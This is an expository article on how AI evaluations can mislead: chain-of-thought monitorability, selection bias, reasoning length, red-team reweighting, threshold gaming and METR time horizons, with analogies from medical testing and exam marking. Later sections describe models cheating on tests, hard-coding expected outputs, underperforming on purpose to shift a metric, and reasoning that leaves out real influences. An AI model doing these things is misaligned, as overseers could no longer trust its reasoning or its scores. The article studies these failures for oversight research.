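The table also shows that accuracy doesn't fully determine the regime. Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard and Llama on GSM8K were right about equally often, but errors carried through to the answer more than three times as often for Gemma. One reason may be that a model's accuracy with written reasoning doesn't measure how much it needs that reasoning. A model can do badly on a task because it lacks a fact that writing out its reasoning wouldn't supply.

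The experiment measures whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it reveals the model's internal computation. A model that adds 5 and 3 in a single pass and also writes "5 + 3 = 8" describes its calculation accurately, even though changing the written 3 to a 7 has no effect on its answer. Conversely, a model may follow every written step and still be influenced by something it never mentions.

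### When reasoning is necessary but incomplete

A model may need to write in order to reach an answer without needing to write about everything that affects it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a version of this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y some property of the output that a reader wants to predict. They show that

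I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The left side is the information the chain of thought gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. The first term on the right is the part that concerns the property Y, and the second is the rest. If the model needs its reasoning to reach the output, the left side is positive, but the first term on the right can still be zero.

Suppose a model has to calculate a number and print it in red or blue. Given only the prompt, a reader considers eight numbers equally likely and both colours equally likely. The chain of thought contains the whole calculation but doesn't mention colour, which the model chooses at random when it answers. The chain of thought supplies three bits of information about the output, enough to identify the number, but the reader can still only guess the colour.

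Anwar and colleagues also show that reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt can raise an ideal reader's accuracy by at most √(2·I(Y; Z | X)). Real readers can do worse, either because they misunderstand the text or because they understand it but fail to recognise the property.

Their proof covers properties of the output. Bürger and colleagues examined a different kind of property, whether a particular fact influenced the answer. In October 2026 they reported cases in which models needed to reason in writing but did not mention an important influence. They distinguish four levels of need:

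| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for |
|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing |
| 1 | Reaching the answer |
| 2 | Processing the influence in question |
| 3.m | Processing that influence in at least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it |

For example, a model diagnosing a patient might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into other units. At level 1, it can then take the patient's age into account in a single pass, so it needs written reasoning to reach the answer but not for age to influence that answer. At level 2, age affects the written calculation itself, and the model can't add the effect of age at the end.

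To measure an influence, Bürger and colleagues ran each case many times with a fact in the prompt and many times without it. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the share without it, then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers given with the fact depended on it. Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis in 50% of runs when the prompt states the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then R is 20%, so sex influenced at least one in five of the correct diagnoses. The monitorability score, which follows earlier work by Guan and colleagues, is the share of correct runs whose chain of thought uses the fact in its reasoning, divided by R and capped at 1. If only 2% of them do, the score is 0.1.

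One score covers all cases in which the difference p₁ − p₀ is above 0.08. A second covers only those in which the model also had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning. If chains of thought were unreliable only where reasoning was unnecessary, the second score would be 1.

On a test with ten thyroid conditions, both scores were close to zero for the patient's sex and for an entry called "query on thyroxine". Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers from the model Qwen3-8B, and the thyroxine entry influenced at least 24%, but the chain of thought almost never used either. On a second medical test, with 48 possible diagnoses, the scores for sex and age were also well below 1.

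These results could still belong to level 1 if the model added the effect of sex after finishing the necessary reasoning. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning the model had written without the fact and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. They then added the fact to the prompt while keeping the text and the model's internal state up to that point fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, which didn't mention it.

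The model may have used different normal ranges for men and women without saying so, as a doctor might. Bürger and colleagues also suggest that the patient's sex may have subtly influenced many steps, or that the model reasoned about it internally. They can't yet tell these explanations apart.

The score assumes that a fact with a sizeable effect is important enough to mention. It also doesn't penalize false mentions, so a model that claimed to use every fact in the prompt would get a perfect score. The tests covered only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. But the score favors the models, because R is a lower bound on the influence. The near-zero results are therefore good evidence that a model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out facts that influenced it.

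These failures are consistent with METR's results. The model needed several steps just to work out each of METR's complex clues, which would probably put them at level 3.m, whereas the patient's sex doesn't need to be worked out. Bürger and colleagues expect chains of thought to become reliable at level 3.m if m is large enough, though they haven't tested this. The failures are also compatible with the coverage scores that Emmons and colleagues report, because a chain of thought can contain every step a reader needs to reach the diagnosis and still omit what made the model favour it.

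### Selecting cases with the same runs

Researchers estimate how much a model needs written reasoning to answer a question from a limited number of runs, so chance affects which questions they select. The measurement is circular if they select questions on which reasoning seemed to help and then use the same runs to measure how much it helped.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without reasoning. A researcher runs every question ten times each way and keeps the ones with at least three more correct answers with reasoning than without. About 13% of the questions pass by luck. Reasoning appears to raise accuracy on those questions by an average of 37 percentage points. If the researcher ran the same questions again, the average gain would be zero.

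METR found a similar problem in the original hint experiments, which had assumed that a model can't answer a question it has failed once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 52 GPQA questions wrongly, then answered 16 of them correctly on a second attempt, both times without a hint. If it had received a hint the second time, researchers would have concluded that it had used the hint and concealed it.

METR therefore kept only maths problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten. This removes most, but not all, of the questions the model can sometimes solve. A question with a 30% chance of success passes this filter only 3% of the time, but one with a 5% chance passes 60% of the time. An occasional genuine solution is likely among thousands of runs, so METR's doubts about its three apparent failures are reasonable.

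Selection can also lower a result, as it does in the score used by Bürger and colleagues, which divides by an effect and includes only cases where that effect is above 0.08. Suppose the true effect is 0.06 and the standard error of its estimate is 0.022. A case passes only if chance raises the estimate above 0.08, and the estimates that pass average about 0.092. The score would then be roughly a third too low, making the chain of thought look less informative than it is.

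Bürger and colleagues avoided this by using one batch of 1,000 runs per condition to select cases and another to calculate the score. The second batch is independent of the selection, so its errors are as likely to be high as low. Some cases with a true effect below 0.08 are still selected, but their measured effects are no longer inflated. Using two batches requires twice as many runs for the same precision.

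Separate runs would also help with the step-alteration experiment, in which Jia and Mu kept any question the model had answered correctly once. On a hard benchmark, more of these correct answers are fragile, and even a harmless change to the text could make them wrong. Jia and Mu checked whether the model had used the altered content. On BIG-Bench Hard, words introduced by the alteration reappeared about twice as often when the final answer was wrong as when the model ignored the alteration, though they were rare in both cases (1.7% and 0.8%). A more direct control would be to reword a step without changing its meaning and count how many answers become wrong.

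### A boundary that differs between models

The tasks that require written reasoning vary between models, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor. In Dhoot's tests, most models had to write out their working to multiply two large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Almost all the models solved simple logic puzzles without written reasoning, but OLMo-3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed it.

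How hard a person would find a task was a poor guide to whether a model needed written reasoning to do it. A model that could not multiply three-digit numbers without writing did no worse when the numbers were longer, and one that could add two terms without writing usually managed a harder formula of the same kind. The length of a model's written reasoning is another possible guide, but a model can write at length about something it could have answered immediately.

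METR expects that models may eventually stop benefiting from written reasoning on the tasks that require it today. Dhoot counters that people will give more capable models harder tasks, such as AI research, which will still require writing. If so, the regime in which written reasoning is informative will shift with the tasks people give to models.

But Bürger and colleagues' levels show why a hard task may not be enough. A model might need to write a lot to understand a difficult programming problem and recognise that it can't solve it. It could then decide in a single pass to cheat by hard-coding the results the tests expect. Its chain of thought would be necessary for the program it submits but might contain nothing about the decision to cheat.

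Developers can test whether each new model needs written reasoning by comparing its accuracy with and without it, which takes little compute. Testing whether the text reveals a particular influence takes far more. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours on data-centre GPUs, which is why they didn't test larger models.

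## Reasoning length as a measure of difficulty, and how the choice of prompts changes it

Harder problems often lead to longer chains of thought, so researchers might use length as a measure of difficulty. Counting tokens takes almost no compute and doesn't require running the model a second time without written reasoning. But how well length predicts difficulty depends heavily on which problems researchers choose.

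### Mazes of known difficulty

Testing the link between reasoning length and difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) defines a maze's difficulty as the number of operations that A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, needs to solve it. Of the cells it has found so far, A* repeatedly examines the one with the lowest sum of steps taken to reach it and estimated steps still to go.

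They trained a language model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 by 30 grid. The training text for each maze contained the complete record of A*'s operations, followed by a shortest path. The model therefore learned to write out a search before its answer, and a perfect imitation would be exactly as long as A*'s record. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, the model gave a valid path 80% of the time.

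All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells. On new Wilson mazes, the model's record was visibly longer when A*'s was longer. This relationship disappeared on mazes in the style of Searchformer, an earlier project, and on mazes carved by a random walk. Palod and colleagues judged this from scatter plots, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

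The model did worst on grids without walls, which a person would find trivial. It gave a valid path for only 5 of 100, and on some of the easiest it kept generating tokens until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Every maze in its training data had a single route, so open grids, which have a huge number of routes, were unlike any it was trained on.

Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it requires. Their results show that length can stop tracking difficulty on unfamiliar problems. The results are weaker evidence that distance from the training data determines length, because showing that would require measuring the distance and comparing it with length. The researchers also infer a low correlation from the fact that few of the model's records matched A*'s in length. But if every record were twice as long as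 A*'s, none would match and the correlation would still be perfect.

The training method matters too. This model learned by copying search records, whereas developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. A model that learns to continue until it finds an answer might show a closer link between length and difficulty, including on unfamiliar problems.

### Puzzles beyond a model's ability

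Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial and open reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

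As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the size at which a model's accuracy fell to almost zero, its reasoning became shorter again, even though most attempts were well below the token limit. The decline was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The correlation between difficulty and reasoning length therefore changes from positive to negative near a model's capability threshold, which differs from model to model.

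Suppose a model's average length at ten levels of difficulty is as follows, and that it stops solving problems after level 7.

| Level of difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, in thousands | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

The correlation between difficulty and length is 0.24 over all ten levels, but a researcher would find a correlation of 1 by testing only levels 1 to 7 and −1 by testing only levels 7 to 10. A chain of 10,000 tokens could come from level 5 or level 8. To tell which, a reader would need to know whether the model usually solves such problems, so its success rate on similar problems could serve as the regime variable.

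Length can also be misleading on easy puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the correct solution early in its reasoning and then explored wrong ones, so much of what it wrote was unnecessary for the answer.

### Objections to the puzzle results

Critics argued that the models failed because they reached their output limit. With 15 disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, and at about ten tokens per move the solution would be several times longer than that limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reply that accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, and that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40.

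This reply is convincing for seven or eight disks but less so for twelve. Listing the 4,095 moves for twelve disks would take about 41,000 tokens, and the models were instructed to write the complete list both in their reasoning and in their answer. The limit may therefore still have affected the largest puzzles.

Another objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. Shojaee and colleagues now use fewer than six pairs and write that a boat for four changes the structure of the problem, though they don't call the larger puzzles unsolvable. Most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so impossible puzzles can't explain the collapse.

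As with exact-match scores, small independent errors can also add up to a collapse. A model with 99% accuracy per move would complete the Tower of Hanoi 28% of the time with seven disks, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. To test whether random variation was responsible, Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens. Its accuracy still collapsed, one disk earlier. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model without randomness can still make a mistake about once every hundred moves.

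A single error rate can't explain the results across puzzles, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. That explanation agrees with the maze experiment, in which familiarity mattered more than the number of operations.

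These objections mostly concern accuracy, but the decline in length may also be partly an artefact. The researchers analysed only attempts that followed the required answer format, which presumably excluded any that ran out of tokens before listing their moves. Those attempts are the longest, so if they were more common on harder puzzles, excluding them would have lowered the average length. This probably explains only a small part of the decline, since most attempts stayed far below the token limit.

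### Length as a confounder

Some researchers look for signs of difficulty in a model's internal states, but length can distort these measures too. The internal state at each token is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. As the model writes, these points form a path. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measures how direct this path is by dividing the straight-line distance from its start to its end by the distance travelled.

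On programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, directness fell as difficulty rose, with a median correlation of −0.73 across six reasoning models. Harder problems also led to longer reasoning, which would produce a negative correlation even if the models did not wander more, because longer paths tend to be less direct. After n random steps of equal length, for example, the distance travelled is proportional to n, but the distance from the start is typically proportional only to √n. Directness is then about 1/√n, or 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.03 after 1,000.

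To remove this effect, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted, for each model, the line

directness = β₀ + β₁ · log N + residual,

where N is the number of tokens. They then correlated the residual with difficulty. The median correlation on Codeforces changed from −0.73 to +0.41, so for a given length of reasoning, the path was more direct on harder problems.

| Type of problem | Reasoning models, corrected | Ordinary models, corrected |
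|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

A Boolean satisfiability problem is to determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Reasoning models differed clearly from comparable ordinary models only in programming. That difference remained when Gjølbye and colleagues used other corrections for length, but its size varied, so the exact value of +0.41 shouldn't be relied on heavily.

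The researchers estimated difficulty from the results of 32 models using item response theory, so their measure describes how hard a problem is for models in general. A problem that is hard for most models may be easy for the one whose path they are studying.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers have studied for decades how the choice of patients affects a test's measured performance. They call this the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Both can differ between groups of patients, even if the test stays the same.

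Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that many diseases are a matter of degree and that errors are most common near the cut-off. Suppose diabetes begins at a fasting glucose level of 7.0 mmol/L, and a test measures the level with a standard error of 0.5. The test would miss about 42% of patients whose true level is 7.1 but only about 2% of those at 8.0, so its sensitivity would be about 58% in a group of very mild cases and 98% in a group of clear ones.

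The difference can change what a doctor should do. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study that compares infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in a study of the general population. If 10% of a doctor's patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the hospital study, but only 50% based on the population study.

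*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) gives a real example, a urine dipstick used to test 366 adults for urinary tract infections at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before seeing any results, doctors estimated each patient's chance of infection from the symptoms. The dipstick's sensitivity was 0.92 among the 107 patients with an estimated chance above 50%, and 0.56 among the other 259.

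The abstract gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.82 to 0.98 for the first figure and 0.03 to 0.79 for the second. The 0.03 is probably a misprint, because an interval around 0.56 that ends at 0.79 should begin near 0.3. Either way, the intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

### How the mix of cases changes the result

If a test has sensitivity sₖ in subgroup k, its sensitivity over everyone is

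measured sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …,

where wₖ is the share of the infected patients who belong to subgroup k. The weights count only infected patients because sensitivity ignores everyone else. The group sizes of 107 and 259 in the dipstick study would therefore be the wrong weights, since the group with fewer symptoms probably had a much lower rate of infection.

Suppose the dipstick has the same sensitivities, 0.92 and 0.56, at two clinics. One is a specialist clinic, where 90% of infected patients have the typical symptoms, and the other is a walk-in clinic, where only 30% do. A second test detects 80% of infections with typical symptoms and 75% of the others.

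| Clinic | Dipstick | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist (90% with typical symptoms) | 88% | 80% |
| Walk-in (30% with typical symptoms) | 67% | 77% |

The mix of patients alone lowers the dipstick's sensitivity by 21 percentage points and reverses the ranking of the two tests. The dipstick is better when more than about 61% of infected patients have typical symptoms. Each clinic's result is correct, but only for a similar mix of patients.

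Leaving out borderline cases gives them zero weight. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) did this on purpose in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, which used 856 blood samples from residents of a German county. As a reference, they measured how well each sample stopped a virus from entering cells, and counted a value of 20 or more as positive. They then recalculated each antibody test's sensitivity without the 241 samples that had values between 1 and 100.

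| Antibody test | All samples | Without borderline samples |
|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |
| The researchers' own test | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| Roche N | 93.9% | 100% |
| Roche S | 97.2% | 99.5% |

Without the borderline samples, the YHLO test appeared to miss 4% of positive samples instead of 15%. The new figures were close to those the manufacturers had published. Einhauser and colleagues think the manufacturers had mostly tested clear cases, because early in the pandemic they had few samples from people without symptoms. The reference measurement also has errors near its own cut-off, so some of the borderline samples that the test appeared to miss may not have been positive.

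A pooled correlation between reasoning length and difficulty also depends on the mix of problems, so it could change if a researcher added more Wilson mazes or more puzzles that the model can't solve. Separate correlations for each kind of problem, and for problems the model usually solves and those it usually fails, would be more informative.

### Safety tests and real use

The averaging formula also applies to AI safety tests. In a red-team test, evaluators try to get harmful answers from a model and usually report the share of prompts that succeed. This share averages the success rates for different kinds of prompt, weighted by how many of each the evaluators included. Many benchmarks consist of openly harmful requests, which resemble the clear cases in a medical study because most current models reliably refuse them.

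*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two such benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Kaur scored the similarity of prompts by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words. The average similarity was 0.18 among prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A method that compares meanings instead of words gave 0.19 and 0.055.

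We'd expect such a gap, since most users don't ask for help with crimes. Real queries also cover so many topics that they may not be very similar even to one another, and their similarity to one another would be a useful baseline. Kaur also reports the distance between whole collections of prompts. By that measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from real queries, which fits poorly with her description of them as partly redundant.

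More important for safety, the queries represent ordinary use, not real attacks. Kaur points out that benchmark prompts could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble what attackers write. Her comparison therefore shows that the benchmark results don't describe ordinary use, but it can't show how well they describe misuse.

Real use also varies over time and between users. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this with WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and OpenAI's models. They trained 81 small models on prompts from particular periods, user groups or places, then tested them on prompts from others, in 192 combinations. In each combination, GPT-4o compared a model's answers with those of a similar model trained on the target period, group or place.

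| What changed | Similarity of prompts (random samples: 0.96) | Lost comparisons | Won comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

A model loses a comparison even if its answer is only slightly worse, so the average loss rate of 73% doesn't mean that performance fell by 73%. The smaller loss over time is partly due to that test's design, because the rival model trained on the earlier months as well as the later ones.

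The measured similarity between prompts did not predict the size of the effect well. Prompts from different user groups were much more alike than prompts from different places, but the loss rates were the same. This may be partly because frequent users often sent the same template with small changes, so the rival model may have trained on prompts nearly identical to those in the test. The experiment concerns how well small models follow instructions, not whether they refuse harmful requests, but it shows that a test on one group's prompts can be a poor guide to performance on another's.

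### Reweighting to the real mix

If evaluators know how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use, they can correct the results of a test that has a different mix of prompts. Let Q(k) be the share of test prompts that are of kind k, and P(k) the share in real use. Evaluators weight each result for a prompt of kind k by P(k)/Q(k), so kinds that are rarer in the test than in real use count more.

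Einhauser and colleagues used this method for their main results. Of the 4,185 people in the full study, 432 had tested positive on at least one of three antibody tests, and the researchers analysed samples from 430 of them. They analysed samples from only 426 of the 3,753 people who had tested negative on all three. Each sample from the negative group therefore represented about 8.8 people, while each of the others represented about one.

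Suppose a developer tests a model with 1,000 harmful requests of three kinds: direct requests, role-play requests that present the harm as fiction, and encoded requests written in a cipher.

| Kind of request | Share of the test | Share of real attempts | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Role play | 15% | 30% | 4% |
| Encoded | 5% | 40% | 20% |

The model gives harmful answers to 2.0% of the test prompts. Reweighting the prompts to match the mix of real attempts raises this rate to 9.4%. It also raises the standard error from 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, because the estimate now depends mostly on 50 encoded requests with a weight of 8 each. If the developer had divided the 1,000 prompts in the same proportions as real attempts, the standard error would have been 0.9 points.

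The precision may be even lower, because evaluators often write many prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond to them similarly. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If the 50 encoded requests came from five templates of ten prompts each, with a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, they would give only as much precision as about 26 independent requests.

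Reweighting fails completely when the test omits a kind of prompt that occurs in real use, because Q(k) is then zero and there are no results to reweight. If the developer had left out encoded requests and reweighted the other two kinds, the estimate would have been 2.3%, and the developer could not have detected the problem from the data. The developer could conclude only that the overall rate lies between 1.4%, if the model refused every encoded request, and 41.4%, if it answered them all.

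A test that finds no harmful answers has the same limitation. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, its true rate on prompts like those is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Kaur shows that this puts no upper limit on the rate in real use, because the model could fail on a kind of prompt that the test almost never includes but users often send. Adding more prompts of the same kinds would lower the 0.57% bound without reducing this risk. The developer has to add the missing kinds, or argue from other evidence that the model would handle them similarly.

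Even when the test set includes every kind of prompt, reweighting assumes that test prompts succeed as often as real prompts of the same kind. An evaluator's encoded requests might be much cruder than a skilled attacker's. Narrower categories make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer prompts in each.

Developers also need to know the real mix, and Kaur is not aware of any large public collection of real attacks. A developer can study attacks on its earlier models, but a new model may attract different users, and attackers change their methods once a safeguard stops the old ones.

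## How thresholds invite manipulation: school exams and AI time horizons

Anyone who cares about a test score, not just an attacker, may change their behaviour in response to the test. When a pass mark decides the result, those just below it have the most to gain from doing so.

Suppose that passing an exam is worth B to a student and that altering a score costs c per point. A student who is d points short can pass at a cost of c × d, so altering the score is worthwhile only for students within B/c points below the pass mark. Points beyond the pass mark add cost but no benefit, so students who have already passed have no reason to alter their scores, and those who do alter them stop at the pass mark.

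If the pass mark is 65 and B/c is 5, every student with a true score between 60 and 65 gets a reported score of 65. With true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the correlation between true and reported scores is still 0.9998, because only one score in twenty changes and none by more than five points. But reported scores can't be used to tell students apart between 60 and 65. The pass rate rises from 35% to 40%, so one pass in eight is undeserved. If the exam gives only whole-number scores, five out of six students with a reported 65 have a lower true score.

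### Pile-ups in New York's exam scores

High-school students in New York State take the Regents Examinations, which are scored from 0 to 100. During the 2000s, students needed at least 65 in five core subjects for a Regents Diploma, while many could earn a lower diploma with 55. Teachers at the student's own school graded the exams. Students could hardly aim for an exact score, because only the graders had the chart that converted points into final scores.

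The marking rules also drew attention to students who had just failed. Teachers had to re-mark maths and science exams with scores from 60 to 64, and principals could order the same for scores from 50 to 54.

*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examines 1.63 million exams that New York City students took between 2003 and 2010. Far fewer scores fell just below the cutoffs of 55 and 65, and far more fell at or just above them, than the rest of the distribution would suggest. The paper estimates that teachers raised 5.7% of all scores to reach a cutoff, and 43.9% of the scores within the narrow range where this was possible.

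Teachers altered the scores of Black and Hispanic students more often than those of other students. This gap largely disappeared among students near a cutoff, so it arose mainly because Black and Hispanic students were more likely to score near one. Schools differed more than these groups did. Teachers raised 24% of the scores just below a cutoff at the school at the 10th percentile, and almost 60% at the school at the 90th.

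In the simple model, such differences would mean that the value of a pass or the cost of altering a score varies between schools. Dee and colleagues found that neither performance pay nor school accountability rules could explain the pattern. They think many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing, in which case B is mostly a benefit to the student rather than to the teacher altering the score.

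In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking exams that scored just below the cutoffs, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools began marking the exams at central locations, and the pile-ups disappeared. The timing is strong evidence that local marking had made the pile-ups possible.

Raising a student's score made it a worse measure of knowledge but increased the student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. It also reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points. Dee and colleagues suggest that some students who passed this way never learned the introductory material well enough for advanced courses.

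### Testing for a break in the distribution

A density test compares the number of cases just above a threshold with the number just below it. Without manipulation, the number of cases should change smoothly from one score to the next. Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores that teachers could have altered. The curve estimates how many exams would have received those scores without manipulation.

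Suppose the curve predicts 100 students at each score from 60 to 65, and teachers raise 40% of the students who scored 60 to 64 up to the pass mark of 65. There are then 60 students at each of the five failing scores and 300 at 65, which is 200 fewer than predicted below the pass mark and 200 more at it. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10 through chance, so these gaps are far too large to be random. But comparing the counts can't identify which 200 of the 300 students with a 65 should have failed.

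Dee and colleagues could use the marking rules to decide in advance which scores to leave out. Searching the data for a suspicious range would have increased the risk of a false alarm. On English exams, one extra essay point typically raised the final score by four points, so they expected the extra students to be spread over scores from 65 to 67 or higher, rather than all at 65.

Scores can also pile up without manipulation. On a 2004 biology exam, 1,820 students scored 77, about twice as many as scored 76 or 78, because two point totals converted to 77. Dee and colleagues adjusted for this. They also counted only each student's first attempt, because students who retake an exam until they pass could produce a pile-up even with honest marking.

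The test fails when manipulation leaves no break in the distribution. If every teacher adds three points to every score, the whole curve shifts but stays smooth. The method measures only the extra manipulation at a cutoff, as Dee and colleagues acknowledge, so the results from 2012 don't show that all lenient marking had ended. The test also fails when some graders push students above the pass mark while others push equal numbers below it. If people don't know exactly where the threshold is, the pile-up may be too spread out to notice.

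A density test also needs many cases near the threshold. A developer might prefer its model to score just below a policy threshold to avoid the extra duties that come with a higher score. But only a handful of models come close to any such threshold in a year, far too few to show whether suspiciously many score just below it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon doesn't have a single pass mark, but each of the tasks behind it does. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors complete most of the tasks to show how long each takes a person, and METR's researchers estimate the rest. A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits the curve

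P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours. This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, with ln t as the difficulty, ln h as the ability and β as the steepness. The 50% time horizon is h. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and does not mean that the model works for 12 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply a very shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6, which predicts a 37% success rate even on a 30-hour task. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it can't check the curve beyond that length.

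According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs both tasks a model can solve and harder ones it can't to estimate the model's time horizon. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Tests made of individual questions have the same problem when they saturate.

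A few tasks can therefore change the estimate considerably. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from the time of Claude Opus 4.5, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, so one or two more successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon. The post argues that a developer could do this by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems.

In principle, a model near the limit of METR's task suite could raise its measured horizon by failing a few easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be shallow to fit occasional failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve predicts more success on long ones.

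### Three ways to count cheating

Developers train models to pass tasks much like these, so a model may learn whatever turns a failure into a pass. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. An honest solution to a 20-hour task takes far more work than one to a 20-minute task, but cheating may take about the same effort on both. If so, cheating saves the most work on the longest tasks, which strongly influence a high time horizon.

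*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026), published in June, reports that METR detected more cheating by this OpenAI model than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
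| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed without cheating. This is a reasonable way to measure how much work a user can expect from the model within the rules, but it underestimates ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved legitimately. Underestimating ability is most worrying when evaluators want to rule out a dangerous capability.

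Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them without cheating as it did on the remaining attempts. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts overstate its ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving them out also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

Counting cheating as success assumes either that the model could have solved the task honestly or that finding a way around the test is the ability being measured. The second assumption might suit a security test, but finding a way around a test doesn't show that the model would do well on a long research project that offers no shortcut.

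The three rules can produce very different horizons. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out and 70% if they count as successes. On a curve with a β of 0.6, these rates correspond to horizons of about 4, 16 and 66 hours. The longest horizon is sixteen times the shortest because the curve is shallow, so moderate differences in success rate correspond to large differences in horizon.

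Under all three rules, cheating that nobody notices counts as success. METR flags suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. METR believes that the instructions to the model and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how much it cheats, so the same model could have a different horizon if these were clearer.

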